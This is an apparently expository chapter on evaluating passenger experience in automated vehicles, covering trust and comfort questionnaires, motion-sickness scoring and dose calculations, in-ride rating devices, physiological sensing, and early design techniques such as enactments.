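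*TRUCE-AV* (2025) describes a simulator study that measured trust and discomfort separately, with a trust questionnaire before and after the study and a discomfort rating from 0 to 100. The best-known trust questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, has 12 statements that people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

| Distrust items | Trust items |
|---|---|
| The system is deceptive | I am confident in the system |
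| It behaves in an underhanded manner | It provides security |
| I am suspicious of its intent, action or outputs | It has integrity |
| I am wary of it | It is dependable |
| Its actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome | It is reliable |
| | I can trust it |
| | I am familiar with it |

To get one score, the evaluator subtracts each distrust answer from 8 and averages all 12 answers. Suppose a first-time passenger gives every distrust item a 2, the first six trust items a 6, and familiarity a 1. The reversed distrust answers add up to 30 and the trust answers to 37, so the score is 67 ÷ 12, or about 5.6. A month later, the same passenger gives familiarity a 7 and answers everything else the same way. The score is now about 6.1, although the only change is that the passenger knows the car better. In a study of repeated rides, the evaluator should report familiarity separately. Separate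 averages for trust and distrust are also useful, because a passenger can have a fair amount of both.

Words such as "underhanded" and "integrity" fit a company better than a car, and people answering the scale have to decide for themselves what "the system" includes. The Delft passengers could have meant the automation, the supposed safety driver, or both. In the Roosevelt Island study, some of the trust on the road was probably trust in the researcher at the wheel. Researchers should therefore tell passengers whether the questions are about the car's driving, the remote staff or the company.

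A higher trust score isn't always better. The man with chest pains would score very high on the Jian scale. To catch his mistake, the evaluator has to ask him factual questions, such as whether anyone is watching the cabin, what the car does if it loses its connection, and whether it will warn him about a cyclist before he opens the door. The evaluator then checks his answers against how the service works. A passenger who scores 6.5 on trust but gets all three answers wrong should worry the company more than one who scores 4 and gets them right.

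### Sense of control and psychological needs

A passenger at Level 4 may have little control and still feel that they have enough, as most people do on a train. Others dislike having so little control. One Delft passenger wanted to be able to intervene when necessary and described herself as someone "who always wants to be a bit in control".

Many of the available questionnaires measure something other than how passengers experience a design. Bhide and colleagues list several on locus of control, the extent to which people think that they, rather than luck or other people, determine what happens to them. This trait is fairly stable, so adding a stop button to the vehicle will probably not change a passenger's score. Such a scale can help explain why two passengers disagree about the same ride, but it is unlikely to show which of two designs is better.

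For comparing designs, the questions have to be about the ride. A planner could ask for agreement from 1 to 7 with three statements and average the answers:

1. I could have stopped the car if I had wanted to.
2. I could have changed where it was going.
3. I could have reached someone for help.

These questions are a starting point and not a validated scale. Evaluators also need to check the answers against how the vehicle actually works, because a disconnected stop button might raise the score as much as a working one.

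Questions can also cover broader psychological needs. Self-determination theory, which Sauer draws on, includes three: autonomy (acting by one's own choice), competence (feeling capable) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Sauer's own research identified nine passenger needs, some practical and some related to pleasure. The DAUX framework for evaluating driving automation also starts from needs.

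A common questionnaire in UX research comes from Sheldon and colleagues (2001). It has three statements for each of ten needs. People rate each statement from 1 to 5 for a particular event, and the evaluator averages the three ratings for each need. One competence item is about feeling "very capable in what I did". This item doesn't suit passengers who did nothing during the ride, and a low score wouldn't necessarily mean the car was at fault. The autonomy items can be more revealing. A blind passenger who crosses town alone for the first time may give them the highest rating on a ride that others find dull.

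Mood questionnaires have a similar problem. The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), which Sauer describes as popular despite criticism, has ten words for positive feelings and ten for negative ones. People rate each word from 1 to 5, and the evaluator totals the two sets separately. The positive words include "alert", "active" and "determined" but not "calm" or "relaxed", so a contented passenger who dozes all the way home would score low on positive feelings.

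### Why passengers get sicker than drivers

Rolnick and Lubow (1991) tested 22 pairs of people on a rotating device to investigate why drivers get less carsick than their passengers. One person in each pair controlled the rotation and the head movements that both made. Both experienced the same motion, but those in control reported significantly fewer symptoms.

The usual explanation is that people get sick when the motion they sense doesn't match the motion their brain expects. Drivers know when they are about to brake, but passengers often don't. The experiment can't show whether control itself helped or only advance knowledge, since the person in control had both. Later work that Peng cites suggests that advance knowledge helps on its own, because unpredictable motion caused more sickness than predictable motion in people who had no control. This is encouraging for designers, who can tell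 robotaxi passengers when the car is about to brake even though they can't give them control of it.

Reading makes carsickness worse because the eyes see a still page while the inner ear detects every turn. This also happens in ordinary cars, but in a driverless car everyone is free to look down. The workshop paper by Peng and Horn's group cites estimates that up to two-thirds of adults have been carsick and that around 10% of passengers in automated vehicles will be.

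The standard quick measure is the Misery Scale, or MISC, on which the passenger gives one number from 0 to 10:

| MISC rating | Symptoms |
|---|---|
| 0 | No problems |
| 1 | Uneasy, but no typical symptoms |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | Dizziness, warmth, headache, sweating or stomach awareness: vague, slight, fairly strong, severe |
| 6, 7, 8 | Nausea: slight, fairly strong, severe |
| 9 | Retching |
| 10 | Vomiting |

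The evaluator takes a rating before the ride and then every minute or so, and agrees beforehand on a rating at which the ride will stop. The ratings are ordered, but the steps between them don't represent equal increases in misery. A passenger with a severe headache gives a 5 and one with slight nausea gives a 6, but the first may well feel worse. Each person's highest rating, the group's median, and the share who reached nausea (6 or more) are therefore safer to report than the mean.

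People also vary greatly in how easily they get motion sick. The Motion Sickness Susceptibility Questionnaire (MSSQ) covers past sickness in settings such as cars, boats and fairground rides. Evaluators can use it to check that two groups are similarly susceptible before concluding that one car has a smoother ride.

### Calculating the motion dose

ISO 2631-1, the international standard on human exposure to vibration, offers a way to estimate sickness from the car's motion alone. The evaluator records acceleration, applies a filter that gives most weight to the slow motions that make people sick, and calculates:

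dose = √( ∫ a² dt )

Here a is the weighted acceleration in m/s², and the integral covers the whole ride in seconds. If the weighted acceleration has a steady average (root mean square) level, this becomes:

dose = a × √T

For 0.5 m/s² over 20 minutes, or 1,200 seconds, the dose is 0.5 × 34.6, which is about 17.3 m/s^1.5. The standard then estimates the percentage of people who will vomit as one-third of the dose:

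17.3 ÷ 3 ≈ 5.8, or about 6%

Doubling the acceleration doubles the dose, but doubling the length of the ride raises it by only about 41%, to 24.5. Short rough stretches can therefore contribute much of the dose. For example, a 20-minute ride might have 5 minutes at 1 m/s² and 15 minutes at 0.2 m/s². The squared accelerations multiplied by time in seconds are 300 and 36, so the dose is √336, or about 18.3, and the five rough minutes account for 89% of the sum under the root. An engineer who wants to reduce sickness on that route should start with those five minutes.

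The 6% estimate needs great caution. The one-third rule comes from people exposed to vertical motion, as on a ship, whereas most of the sickening motion in a car is horizontal, from braking, accelerating and turning. The rule also covers only vomiting, and a service would have a serious problem long before 6% of its passengers vomited. Even if the figure were right, there would be about a 30% chance that nobody in a test group of 20 vomited.

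The dose also never goes down, although people recover while a car waits at the kerb. It is the same for everyone in the car, whether they are driving, looking out or reading, so it can't reproduce the difference that Rolnick and Lubow found. It works better for comparing two driving styles on the same route than for predicting how many people will be ill. The MISC is still needed to find out how passengers feel.

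### Freedom to use the time

Being able to read, work or sleep is one of the main attractions of not driving, and evaluators sometimes treat a passenger's willingness to do these things as a sign of comfort. Peng and Bazilinskyy's group mention this idea but caution that researchers have not clearly established the link.

The Delft interviews show why it is uncertain whether passengers will do other things in a future automated vehicle. Ten passengers were positive about the idea and eight were hesitant. Some of the hesitant passengers wanted more rides first, to see that the car was reliable. Others felt they ought to keep watch, even if there was little they could do. But one man didn't want to work because he was enjoying the ride and would rather work at home.

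Three questions separate these cases: what the passenger wanted to do, what they did, and what stopped them if the two differed. Suppose 12 of 20 passengers wanted to read or work and nine of them did. The useful figure is 9 out of 12, or 75%, rather than 9 out of 20, because the other eight were doing what they wanted. If feeling sick stopped two of the remaining three and the car's repeated braking stopped the third, the designers also know what to work on. With only 12 people, the 75% is a rough figure.

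### Two broader questionnaires

The User Experience Questionnaire (UEQ) has 26 pairs of opposite words, such as "confusing" and "clear", with seven steps between them. The evaluator scores each pair from −3 for the negative end to +3 for the positive end, then averages the scores within each of six scales. Under the UEQ guidelines, averages above 0.8 are positive and those below −0.8 are negative.

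| UEQ scale | Pairs | Example | What could mislead in a driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | 6 | Unpleasant / pleasant | Little, if passengers know what they are rating |
| Perspicuity (clarity) | 4 | Complicated / easy | Passengers may be thinking of the app |
| Efficiency | 4 | Slow / fast | Could refer to the screen or the car's speed |
| Dependability | 4 | Unpredictable / predictable | A first ride gives little basis for judging |
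| Stimulation | 4 | Boring / exciting | A boring ride may be exactly what people want |
| Novelty | 4 | Conventional / inventive | Likely to fall as rides become routine |

After a quiet ride home, a passenger might score the four dependability pairs at 3, 2, 3 and 2, averaging 2.5, and the stimulation pairs at 3, −2, −1 and 0, averaging zero. Few people want a taxi ride to be exciting, so the zero matters less than it might for a consumer product. The evaluator should decide before the study which scales ought to score high. The evaluator also has to tell passengers in the instructions whether they are rating the ride, the screen or the booking app.

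The Autonomous Vehicle Acceptance Model (AVAM), which Hewitt and colleagues published in 2019, has 26 statements that people rate on a 7-point scale of agreement. The statements cover nine factors: expected performance, expected effort, attitude, other people's influence, practical support, confidence in one's own ability, anxiety, perceived safety, and intention to use the vehicle. The evaluator reverses the scores for any items worded in the opposite direction, then averages the scores for each factor. A high score for anxiety is bad.

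Hewitt and colleagues tested the AVAM in surveys of 54 and 187 people, who judged descriptions of vehicles at six levels of automation, so it is a good measure of expectations. A planner could give it to people before their first driverless ride and again afterwards, with the tenses changed, to see how the ride changed their views.

### The psychological safety framework

Passengers generally fill in questionnaires after a ride, when the car has already been built. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to look for psychological harm during design. It divides psychological safety into trust, perceived control, predictability and perceived support, such as explanations, warnings and help after an incident. An earlier version of the framework had ten components, including comfort.

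The method adapts a technique that safety engineers use for physical accidents:

1. List the losses to avoid, such as a loss of trust, with a severity for each. Then list the hazards that could cause them, and set goals for preventing those.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and assign the goals to those parts.
3. Take each action, such as braking, and ask what happens if it is missing, badly done, mistimed, or too long or short.
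4. Write out how each failure could come about, and grade the scenarios so that designers know which need the most rigour.

Sirgabsou and colleagues give the example of a Level 4 car that turns into a narrow street just as a dog pulls a pedestrian out from between parked cars. The pedestrian and dog stop in time, but the car makes an abrupt emergency stop instead of slowing and going around them. The passenger is startled and worries about being hit from behind. Sirgabsou and colleagues grade the abrupt braking C and the lack of an explanation B. Their scale is modelled on one in which D is the level requiring the most rigour.

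The exercise is useful because it can help a design team find an unexplained stop before any passenger experiences one, but its severity ratings are much less reliable. Rating surprise S1 and shock S3 makes sense, but fear is rated S2 as a loss of predictability and S3 as a loss of perceived safety, a difference passengers would presumably not notice. Sirgabsou and colleagues present the ratings as early approximations, and they worked through only one scenario without testing it on passengers.

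The framework also still assumes a driver. One goal is that the "human driver" must be able to re-engage with the vehicle after an unexpected event. For a robotaxi, the goal would have to be that passengers know what is happening and can reach support. The suggested measures of perceived support include the time to take control and the car's distance within its lane, neither of which describes a passenger. Sirgabsou and colleagues acknowledge that their example may not cover occupants who aren't operators.

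Much of the framework overlaps with Peng's account of comfort, although the two arrange the pieces differently:

| Quality | In Peng's account of comfort | In the psychological safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Contributes to psychological comfort | One of the four components |
| Perceived safety | Contributes to psychological comfort | Grouped with trust |
| Sense of control | Its absence adds to discomfort | One of the four components |
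| Predictability | Natural driving, awareness and expectations | One of the four components |
| Explanations and help | Communication with the car | Perceived support |
| Heat, noise, vibration, seat | The physical layer | Not covered |
| Freedom to use the time | Contributes to psychological comfort | Not covered |

Trust is therefore a cause of comfort in one scheme, while in the earlier version of the other, both were parts of psychological safety. The evidence doesn't show which is right, and a planner doesn't have to choose. But combining trust, perceived safety and comfort into a single score would be a mistake, because one abrupt stop could lower all three and be counted three times. Measuring them separately lets the planner see which ones the stop affected. Under either scheme, a robotaxi study needs separate questions about heat, noise and sickness.

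### Faults in the answers

Body signals are hard to interpret without asking people how they feel, so automatic measurement won't avoid the problems with questionnaires. Bhide and colleagues describe several sources of error in the answers, and study planners can reduce most of them.

When people have never ridden in a self-driving car, their answers depend heavily on how the survey describes it. "Would you feel safe in a self-driving car?" might bring to mind a robotaxi, a Tesla or something from a film. Their answers should be reported separately from those of people who have had a ride, and the two should never be averaged.

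Participants may also want to please the researchers. Someone who has just had a free ride in an impressive car, with its makers waiting outside, is unlikely to call it horrible. It helps to let participants answer privately on a tablet, or to use an interviewer who didn't design the car. Comparing two designs with the same people also helps, because if politeness adds a point to both ratings, the difference between them stays the same. This stops working near the top of the scale, where a polite passenger may give both designs the highest rating despite preferring one.

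Some people agree with almost anything. If a passenger answers 6 to all 12 items on the Jian scale, the seven trust items stay at 6, but the five distrust items become 2 after reversal. The overall score is (42 + 10) ÷ 12, or about 4.3, so reverse scoring keeps this habit from looking like high trust. The evaluator should still check for such answers, because a passenger with mixed feelings can get the same score.

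Badly written questions can also produce answers that are hard to interpret. In one simulator study that Peng criticises, participants pressed one of two buttons to show whether the car's behaviour was "safe/natural/comfortable", so a passenger who felt safe but queasy had no correct button. Bhide and colleagues give the example of "Using an automated car would be useful in my daily life", which one person may answer with commuting in mind and another with shopping.

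Finally, many scales assume that the person drives. Researchers have defined natural driving as the style "closest to your own", and Devriendt and colleagues had participants rate how close the car's style was to theirs. All 23 held a driving licence, so they could answer. In Delft, six of the 27 passengers drove rarely or never, and "like a good taxi driver" would be a better comparison for them.

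Rewording an item can change what it measures, so earlier evidence for the scale no longer fully applies. Before using a new version, the evaluator can ask five or six passengers to read each item aloud and explain it in their own words. This can reveal misreadings before data collection begins, such as a passenger taking "the system is reliable" to mean that the car will turn up on time.

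## Measuring during the ride: knobs, apps and body signals

Even a well-written questionnaire gives only one set of answers for a whole ride. If a 20-minute trip has 15 turns and 12 stops, engineers can't tell from a comfort rating of 6 out of 10 which turns or stops to change. The passenger may also have forgotten a sharp stop in the third minute before anyone asks about it.

Schneider and colleagues encountered this limit in the first of their eight studies in Karlsruhe, Germany. Thirty-six people rode for about 8 minutes in an automated shuttle in ordinary traffic, half of them with a display of the vehicle's driving data. Those with the display gave significantly better ratings for ease of use, enjoyment and sense of control, but the groups did not differ significantly on the other scales, which included trust and perceived safety. A questionnaire suited this comparison because the display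 was on for the whole ride. But the questionnaire couldn't show how passengers reacted to particular situations, so the researchers developed an app for rating situations during the ride.

Ratings during a ride can also capture effects that measurements of the car's motion would miss. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, 32 people in a moving simulator in Leuven, Belgium, turned a knob to show their comfort while a car took a bend and stopped at a stop sign. The car drove either calmly or more dynamically, with or without a pedestrian crossing. The pedestrian made no significant difference to the lowest comfort rating when the car drove calmly, but roughly doubled the drop in comfort when it drove dynamically, even though the car braked exactly the same way with and without the pedestrian.

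### Choosing a rating device

| Device | What the passenger does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Knob | Turns it to a number, such as 0 for extremely uncomfortable, 5 for neutral and 10 for extremely comfortable | It stays where it is if the passenger forgets about it |
| Spring-loaded lever | Presses harder as discomfort grows | No pressure can mean comfort or inattention |
| App | Taps a face or number after something happens | The passenger has to look at a screen |
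| Prompt | Gives a number when a screen or person asks | The evaluator chooses the moment |

The Karlsruhe app, SAMotion, has three faces for each of three qualities: how pleasant the passenger feels, how excited or calm, and how much in control. A lever records only one quality, but passengers can use it without looking at it.

A study can also combine devices. In the *TRUCE-AV* simulator study, 31 people held a lever for reporting discomfort throughout two drives. After each event or quiet stretch, they also answered an on-screen prompt to rate their trust from 1 to 10. The car kept driving while they answered.

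Continuous ratings provide more data than occasional ones, but the data aren't necessarily better. *Development and Evaluation of Comfort Assessment Approaches for Passengers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Su, Brooks and Jia, 2023) compared continuous pressing with occasional ratings on a smartphone. The smartphone ratings were generally more repeatable and less biased, though processing the continuous data afterwards could narrow the gap. Six prompts are probably enough to find out which of six stops was worst. Continuous rating is more useful when nobody knows beforehand where problems will occur.

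### Instructions and missing answers

According to Peng and colleagues, researchers rarely discuss the practical problems of measuring comfort. In one of the few detailed accounts, from Leuven, one person misunderstood the knob, another seems to have turned it the wrong way during one drive, and two barely used it until the end. Researchers should therefore ask passengers to rate a single quality, tell them which direction means worse, and ask them to return the device to its resting position when the feeling passes. A short practice ride will catch most misunderstandings.

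What participants are told can also change their experience. To keep participants attentive, the Leuven researchers falsely told them before the final drives that the car might hit a pedestrian. One participant objected that the warning had made the dynamic driving seem more aggressive.

A lack of input is the hardest response to interpret. Beggiato, Hartwich and Krems (2018), in *Using Smartbands, Pupillometry and Body Motion to Detect Discomfort in Automated Driving*, had 40 people ride towards the back of a slower truck in a fixed simulator, three times in each of two sessions. The car braked only 9 metres from the truck, yet participants did not use the discomfort lever in 32 of the 240 approaches. Some may have felt fine, and others may have forgotten the lever. A quick question at the end of the ride would help to distinguish the two.

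Researchers also have to decide which ratings to discard. The Leuven team removed ratings that differed too much between two identical drives, based on a statistical comparison and their own inspection of the curves. For one of the four conditions, they discarded the knob data of 11 of the 32 participants. Some of these people had probably misused the knob, but others may have felt differently the second time. The team also excluded a participant who said it was normal for a car to "nudge" a pedestrian, although that opinion, while alarming, doesn't make the person's ratings faulty. A planner should write the exclusion rules before seeing the ratings, then report the results with and without the discarded data.

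The lever seems to capture something stable about each person. Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving*, invited 28 people back to a simulator after a year. Average discomfort on the same city drive correlated at 0.71 between the two visits, and correlations between all the drives ranged from 0.62 to 0.82. Of the seven people who never pressed the lever on the first city drive, four didn't press it a year later either.

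These correlations show that people who reported a lot of discomfort once tended to do so again, but not whether they disliked the same turns, because the researchers averaged each person's ratings over the whole drive. People who habitually press hard would also raise the correlation. The group's average curves are better evidence, because they rose and fell at much the same places in both years. Discomfort was highest at roadworks on a city highway, followed by approaches to red lights. Beggiato and colleagues suggest that passengers may doubt whether the car has detected the light, which a simple message could resolve.

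### Matching ratings to what the car did

A rating is useful only if the evaluator can match it to a moment in the vehicle data. In their 2018 experiment, Beggiato and colleagues synchronised the clocks of all their recording devices over a network. The simulator took 60 readings a second, the wristband 10 and the motion cameras 120. They added the current value from every other device to each simulator reading, which gave them one table with a common timeline.

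Such a table can appear to contain more data than were collected. *TRUCE-AV* matched every signal to the lever's 300 readings a second, although the heart-rate sensor took only one. A 12-minute drive therefore has 216,000 rows but only 720 heart-rate readings. A statistical test that treats the rows as independent would greatly exaggerate the certainty of the result.

In Karlsruhe, the app sent each tap to the car's computer over Wi-Fi, and phone and car data differed by an average of 200 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels less than 3 metres in that time. The passenger's own delay matters far more, because they have to notice the feeling, judge it and find the right button:

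distance travelled before the rating = speed × delay

If a passenger taps 3 seconds after an event, a car moving at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) has already travelled about 42 metres. An evaluator who looks only at where the tap occurred might blame a smooth stretch of road for a problem caused by the bend before it.

Subtracting a fixed 3 seconds from every rating won't fully solve this, because people differ and sometimes react early. In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022) had 30 people drive a Toyota Corolla on Dutch roads and squeeze a sensor when they perceived risk. During hard braking, the average rating peaked 2.35 seconds before the braking did, presumably because people had seen the problem coming. It is safer to choose a window around each event in advance, such as from 5 seconds before the braking starts to 10 seconds after it ends,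 and take the worst rating within it. If the windows for two events overlap, the evaluator may be unable to separate them.

Taking each person's worst rating also captures brief drops in comfort that averaging across passengers can understate. If one passenger's comfort drops from 8 to 2 for two seconds, and another's does the same three seconds later, their average curve never falls below 5. Each person's lowest rating, 2, describes the event much better.

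### When rating changes the ride

Having to report every uncomfortable moment makes passengers look for such moments and makes it harder for them to read or doze, which many want to do. Of the 30 participants in the study by Stapel and colleagues, six found the rating task distracting, 15 sometimes forgot to press, and 15 sometimes pressed late. Only eight had no difficulty. The participants were drivers with other things to do, so passengers might manage better, but a passenger absorbed in a film could easily forget too.

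Stapel and colleagues also asked for a spoken trust rating every 40 seconds, which would mean 30 interruptions in a 20-minute robotaxi ride. A planner can test whether rating during the ride affects passengers by giving the rating device to only half of them, then comparing the two groups' answers to the same questionnaire afterwards. If the passengers who rated the ride as they went felt noticeably less relaxed, their ratings may still show which stop was worst, but not how relaxing an ordinary ride would be.

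### The Karlsruhe studies

Body signals could reduce the need for interruptions, and Schneider and colleagues tested several in their eight studies. They describe these as field studies with automated vehicles in real traffic, with 144 participants in total. The numbers they give for the individual studies add up to 143:

| Study | Participants | Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | Shuttle in traffic | Test the questionnaire, with and without a display |
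| 2 | 11 | Film clips indoors | Check the rating app |
| 3 | 6 | Shuttle on a quiet campus | Test brain signals and a camera |
| 4 | 10 | Car in traffic | Test brain signals, heart rate and breathing |
| 5 | 16 | Car in traffic | Detect head direction from video |
| 6 | 18 | Bicycles in traffic | Detect head direction from video |
| 7 | 14 | Shuttle in traffic | Compare two displays |
| 8 | 32 | Car in traffic | Try the final combination |

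Excluding the film viewers and cyclists, 114 people rode in an automated vehicle. German law required a safety operator on every ride, and in the car this person sat behind the wheel, next to the participant. The participants therefore had somebody to rely on, like the older passengers in Delft.

In a small test of the app, six people rated film clips with an established set of drawings and five rated them with the app. The two groups' ratings correlated at 0.88 for pleasantness, 0.71 for excitement and 0.90 for control. This suggests that the app's simpler faces work about as well as the drawings for ranking film clips. But the participants rated each clip after it ended, so the study doesn't show how well people use the app to rate events as they happen in a moving car.

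Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the head. In the campus study, a computer model used data from a four-electrode headband to detect whether people were looking at a tablet, with 84% accuracy. The model was more accurate when the researchers left in the interference from blinks and head movements, so it may have detected the movement of looking down more than brain activity. A camera can detect that movement without a headband. Schneider and colleagues dropped EEG because the headband's timing was unreliable, and larger sets of electrodes would be impractical and could be dangerous under hard braking.

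They also dropped heart rate, measured with a smartwatch, after finding no significant relationship with the car's data or people's feelings. This is weak evidence against heart rate in general, because only ten people wore the watch in the car. Those people also didn't use the app during the ride, so there were no moment-by-moment ratings to compare with their heart rates.

Breathing was more promising. In the final study, 32 passengers wore chest belts that measured their breathing. The researchers took each person's ten highest breathing rates, marked where they occurred on the route and counted them in 25-metre blocks. Most clusters were at junctions. Clusters of app ratings appeared at similar places shortly afterwards, as one would expect if people breathe faster before they reach for the tablet.

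However, every passenger has ten highest breathing rates, even on a dull ride, and slow stretches collect more of them by chance. If the peaks fell at random, the expected number in a block would be:

peaks expected = 10 × passengers × time in block ÷ length of ride

On a 20-minute ride with 32 passengers, a block where the car waits for 30 seconds would collect 8 peaks by chance, while a block it crosses in 3 seconds would collect 0.8. A cluster at a traffic light may therefore show little more than that the car stopped there. Schneider and colleagues recognise that speed affects their map, and point to a more convincing cluster where the car was going faster than 30 km/h. Six passengers had a peak there, when a lane change took the car unusually close to the kerb.

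The match between breathing and ratings needs a similar check. Passengers also have more time to rate a junction while they wait at it, so waiting time alone could produce clusters there on both maps. The match would be more persuasive if, after allowing for time spent at the junction, the same passengers who breathed faster there also rated it a few seconds later.

### Faces that stay neutral

A camera is less intrusive than a belt, and software can label a face as happy, sad, angry, disgusted, surprised, afraid or neutral. The Leuven researchers tested whether these labels show when passengers feel unsafe. Besides the knob and a webcam, they used fingertip electrodes to measure skin conductance, chest electrodes to measure heart activity, and eye-tracking glasses. They analysed faces only from the dynamic drive with the pedestrian, which produced the greatest discomfort.

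Data from 24 of the 32 participants were usable. Some of the others gave inconsistent ratings, and in some cases the software couldn't read the face reliably because of glasses, a downward look or skin tone. The problem with skin tone is serious for a public service, because the measure would miss some passengers' reactions.

Of the 24 people, 15 had a neutral expression throughout. Eight of the other nine looked happy, usually after the pedestrian had crossed, and four looked surprised. Fear was never the main expression and made up 0.19% of the software's total score, compared with 92% for neutral. The smiles may have been relief, but an automatic system could easily have recorded a frightening stop as a pleasant one.

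The software is one possible cause. It was known to be weak at recognising fear, and the webcam was above eye level in a dim room. Another program the team tried labelled every face neutral, even when they exaggerated their own expressions. But the researchers also watched the recordings themselves and found no visible reactions that the main program had missed. Participants knew they were in a simulator, so they might show more fear in a real car.

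Beggiato, Rauh and Krems (2021), in *Multi-camera Face Tracking for Estimating User's Discomfort with Automated Vehicle Operations*, got a more encouraging result by measuring small facial movements instead of labelling emotions. They combined two simulator studies, with 81 people in total, that used the same truck approach as in 2018. On average, people pressed and stretched their lips, raised their upper eyelids and closed their eyes less when they reported discomfort.

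The two results are compatible because a slight tightening of the lips can show up in an average over dozens of people without being visible as fear on any one face. Beggiato and colleagues say that detecting discomfort in individuals remains difficult. Their averages also look more certain than they should, because they treated views of the same moment from different cameras as separate data, turning 192 periods of discomfort into 428 sequences.

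### Heart rate, skin conductance and pupils

Stress is supposed to raise the heart rate, make the skin sweat and widen the pupils. Sweat increases the skin's conductance, which electrodes can measure. Researchers who looked for these changes in cars got conflicting results:

| Signal | Beggiato and colleagues (2018), during reported discomfort | Stapel and colleagues, on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Fell | Rose with hard braking, but not with reported risk |
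| Skin conductance | No change at the wrist | The clearest response, at the foot, but in fewer than half of risky events |
| Pupil size | Increased | Increased with hard braking, but not with reported risk |

Heart rate fell, although Beggiato and colleagues had predicted a rise. They suggest that the heart may slow when people prepare to act, as it does before a golf putt. That is plausible for somebody who expects to hit a truck, but it means a rise and a fall could both count as discomfort, and an evaluator who accepts either can't be proved wrong. Bhide and colleagues describe another experiment in which passengers' hearts beat faster during a ride than at rest. Their hearts beat no faster under assertive driving than gentle driving, even though the assertive driving felt worse.

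Sensor position may explain some of the disagreement about skin conductance, because the outer wrist is less sensitive than the fingers. The Leuven team put electrodes on people's fingertips and used the largest response to tell dynamic from calm drives with 74% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. They excluded six people whose readings were suspiciously low, probably because the straps were too loose. The result doesn't isolate the effect of fear, because the dynamic drive also moved people's bodies more.

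Pupils respond strongly to light, so driving out of a tunnel can hide the effect of a frightening lorry. Beggiato and colleagues corrected only roughly for the brightness of the scene. They also lost many measurements, partly because people who wore glasses couldn't wear the eye tracker. Their pupil result comes from 65 of the 208 periods of discomfort in the full experiment.

Averages across many events are also a poor guide to single events. Stapel and colleagues trained a computer model to recognise risky events from ten seconds of heart, skin and pupil data. It flagged 58.6% of the risky events and correctly left 63.7% of the uneventful periods unflagged. A 20-minute ride has 120 ten-second periods. If six of them were risky and the model performed equally well, it would flag about 3.5 of the six and 41 of the other 114, so more than nine out of ten alarms would be false.

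The car's motion may predict the knob rating better than skin conductance does. The Leuven team trained a model to predict the rating, and its average error was 1.33 points using only the car's acceleration, 1.66 using only skin conductance, and 1.35 using both. The comparison is biased towards acceleration, because every participant experienced the same few drives and the model could learn them. Still, adding skin conductance did not reduce the error below what the model achieved with acceleration data, which the car was already recording.

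### What a body signal can't tell you

A widened pupil or a damp fingertip is a sign of arousal, or general alertness, which has many causes. A passenger's breathing may speed up because a lorry comes too close, the car passes the stadium where their team is playing, or they are telling the safety operator about their holiday. In the fourth Karlsruhe study, some breathing peaks occurred where nothing interesting had happened on the road, and Schneider and colleagues suspected that conversation had caused them. They had no sound recordings to check this, so they added a microphone in the final study.

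Other causes are harder to rule out. In a doctoral thesis on drivers, Radhakrishnan found that rapid changes in skin conductance tracked workload as well as discomfort during automation. Bhide and colleagues cite evidence that skin conductance also rises with motion sickness, and warn that temperature, humidity and movement can affect it. A passenger answering a difficult email on a warm day could produce readings much like those of a frightened one.

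Fear may usually make people sweat, but sweating isn't good evidence of fear if work, heat and nausea cause it more often. Passengers can't easily fake body signals, and the measurement of sweat is objective, but calling it discomfort is an interpretation, which researchers test against what passengers report. A model trained on knob ratings will also reproduce their errors, including ratings that were too high because passengers were too polite to turn the knob down.

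### When body signals are worth collecting

Body signals are most useful for comparing one person's responses to different versions of the same event, because normal values vary so much between people. If 30 passengers experience each of two braking styles ten times, in random order, a small difference in skin conductance can become detectable despite random variation. The evaluator should keep the cabin's light and temperature steady, record sound, and report how many passengers' data they lost.

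Body signals can also help when asking questions would disrupt what the evaluator wants to study. A passenger can't rate a ride while asleep, but a breathing belt or a pressure mat in the seat could show whether gentle braking disturbs sleepers less than hard braking. In their 2018 experiment, Beggiato and colleagues found that people pushed back into their seats as the car neared the truck, and the mat detected this without being attached to the body.

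For a small study of awake passengers, it is usually better to record the car's acceleration, collect a few ratings and spend the remaining money on interviews. Heart-rate data is expensive to interpret, even though the watch that records it is cheap.

If the evaluator uses a breathing belt, peaks in breathing can help them choose what to ask about. After the ride, the passenger watches short clips of the road from five moments when their breathing peaked and five when it didn't, in random order, and says what they remember feeling at each. The interviewer isn't told which clips are which, so they can't steer the answers. If passengers recall being uneasy in four of the five peak clips and only one of the others, the peaks are a useful guide to what to discuss. If they recall unease equally often in both, the evaluator can do without the belt on later rides.

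## Staging a driverless ride before the vehicle exists

Rating knobs and breathing belts need a ride to measure, but a team designing a new driverless shuttle may not have a working vehicle for years. Until then, the team can stage the ride. *Design techniques for exploring automotive interaction in the drive towards automation* (Pettersson and Ju, 2017) surveys six techniques for early design work: enactments, contextual inquiry (watching and questioning people in the setting where they normally do an activity), scale scenarios, Wizard of Oz studies, field experiments, and video and animation. The table lists ways to replace the missing vehicle in rough order of cost, and adds design metaphors and a hired actor to the techniques in the survey.

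| Method | What it takes | A question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Acting with chairs and props | A room, some paper and a day | What should happen when a passenger wants to get out early? |
| Design metaphors | The same, plus a set of cards | How much should the car talk? |
| Scale model | A road map and toy cars | Where should the car wait outside a hospital? |
| Immersive video | Three cameras, three projectors and some editing | Do passengers understand the messages about the next stop? |
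| Video with an actor | The same, plus an actor for every session | How does it feel when a stranger gets in? |
| Real car with a hidden driver | A converted vehicle, trained drivers and ethical approval | How comfortable is a ride through town? |

### Four chairs on a paper car

For an enactment, the team draws the outline of a car on paper, lays it on the floor and puts four chairs on it. One person plays the passenger, another plays the car, and a third announces what is happening on the road. They act out a short episode, then swap roles and try it differently.

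Strömberg, Pettersson and Ju (2018), in *Horse, Butler or Elevator?*, used this method in three workshops with 27 people from industry and universities. Eight groups designed how a Level 4 car and its user would communicate. The third workshop offered a choice of settings, and most of its participants preferred the chairs to a simple simulator with a projected film.

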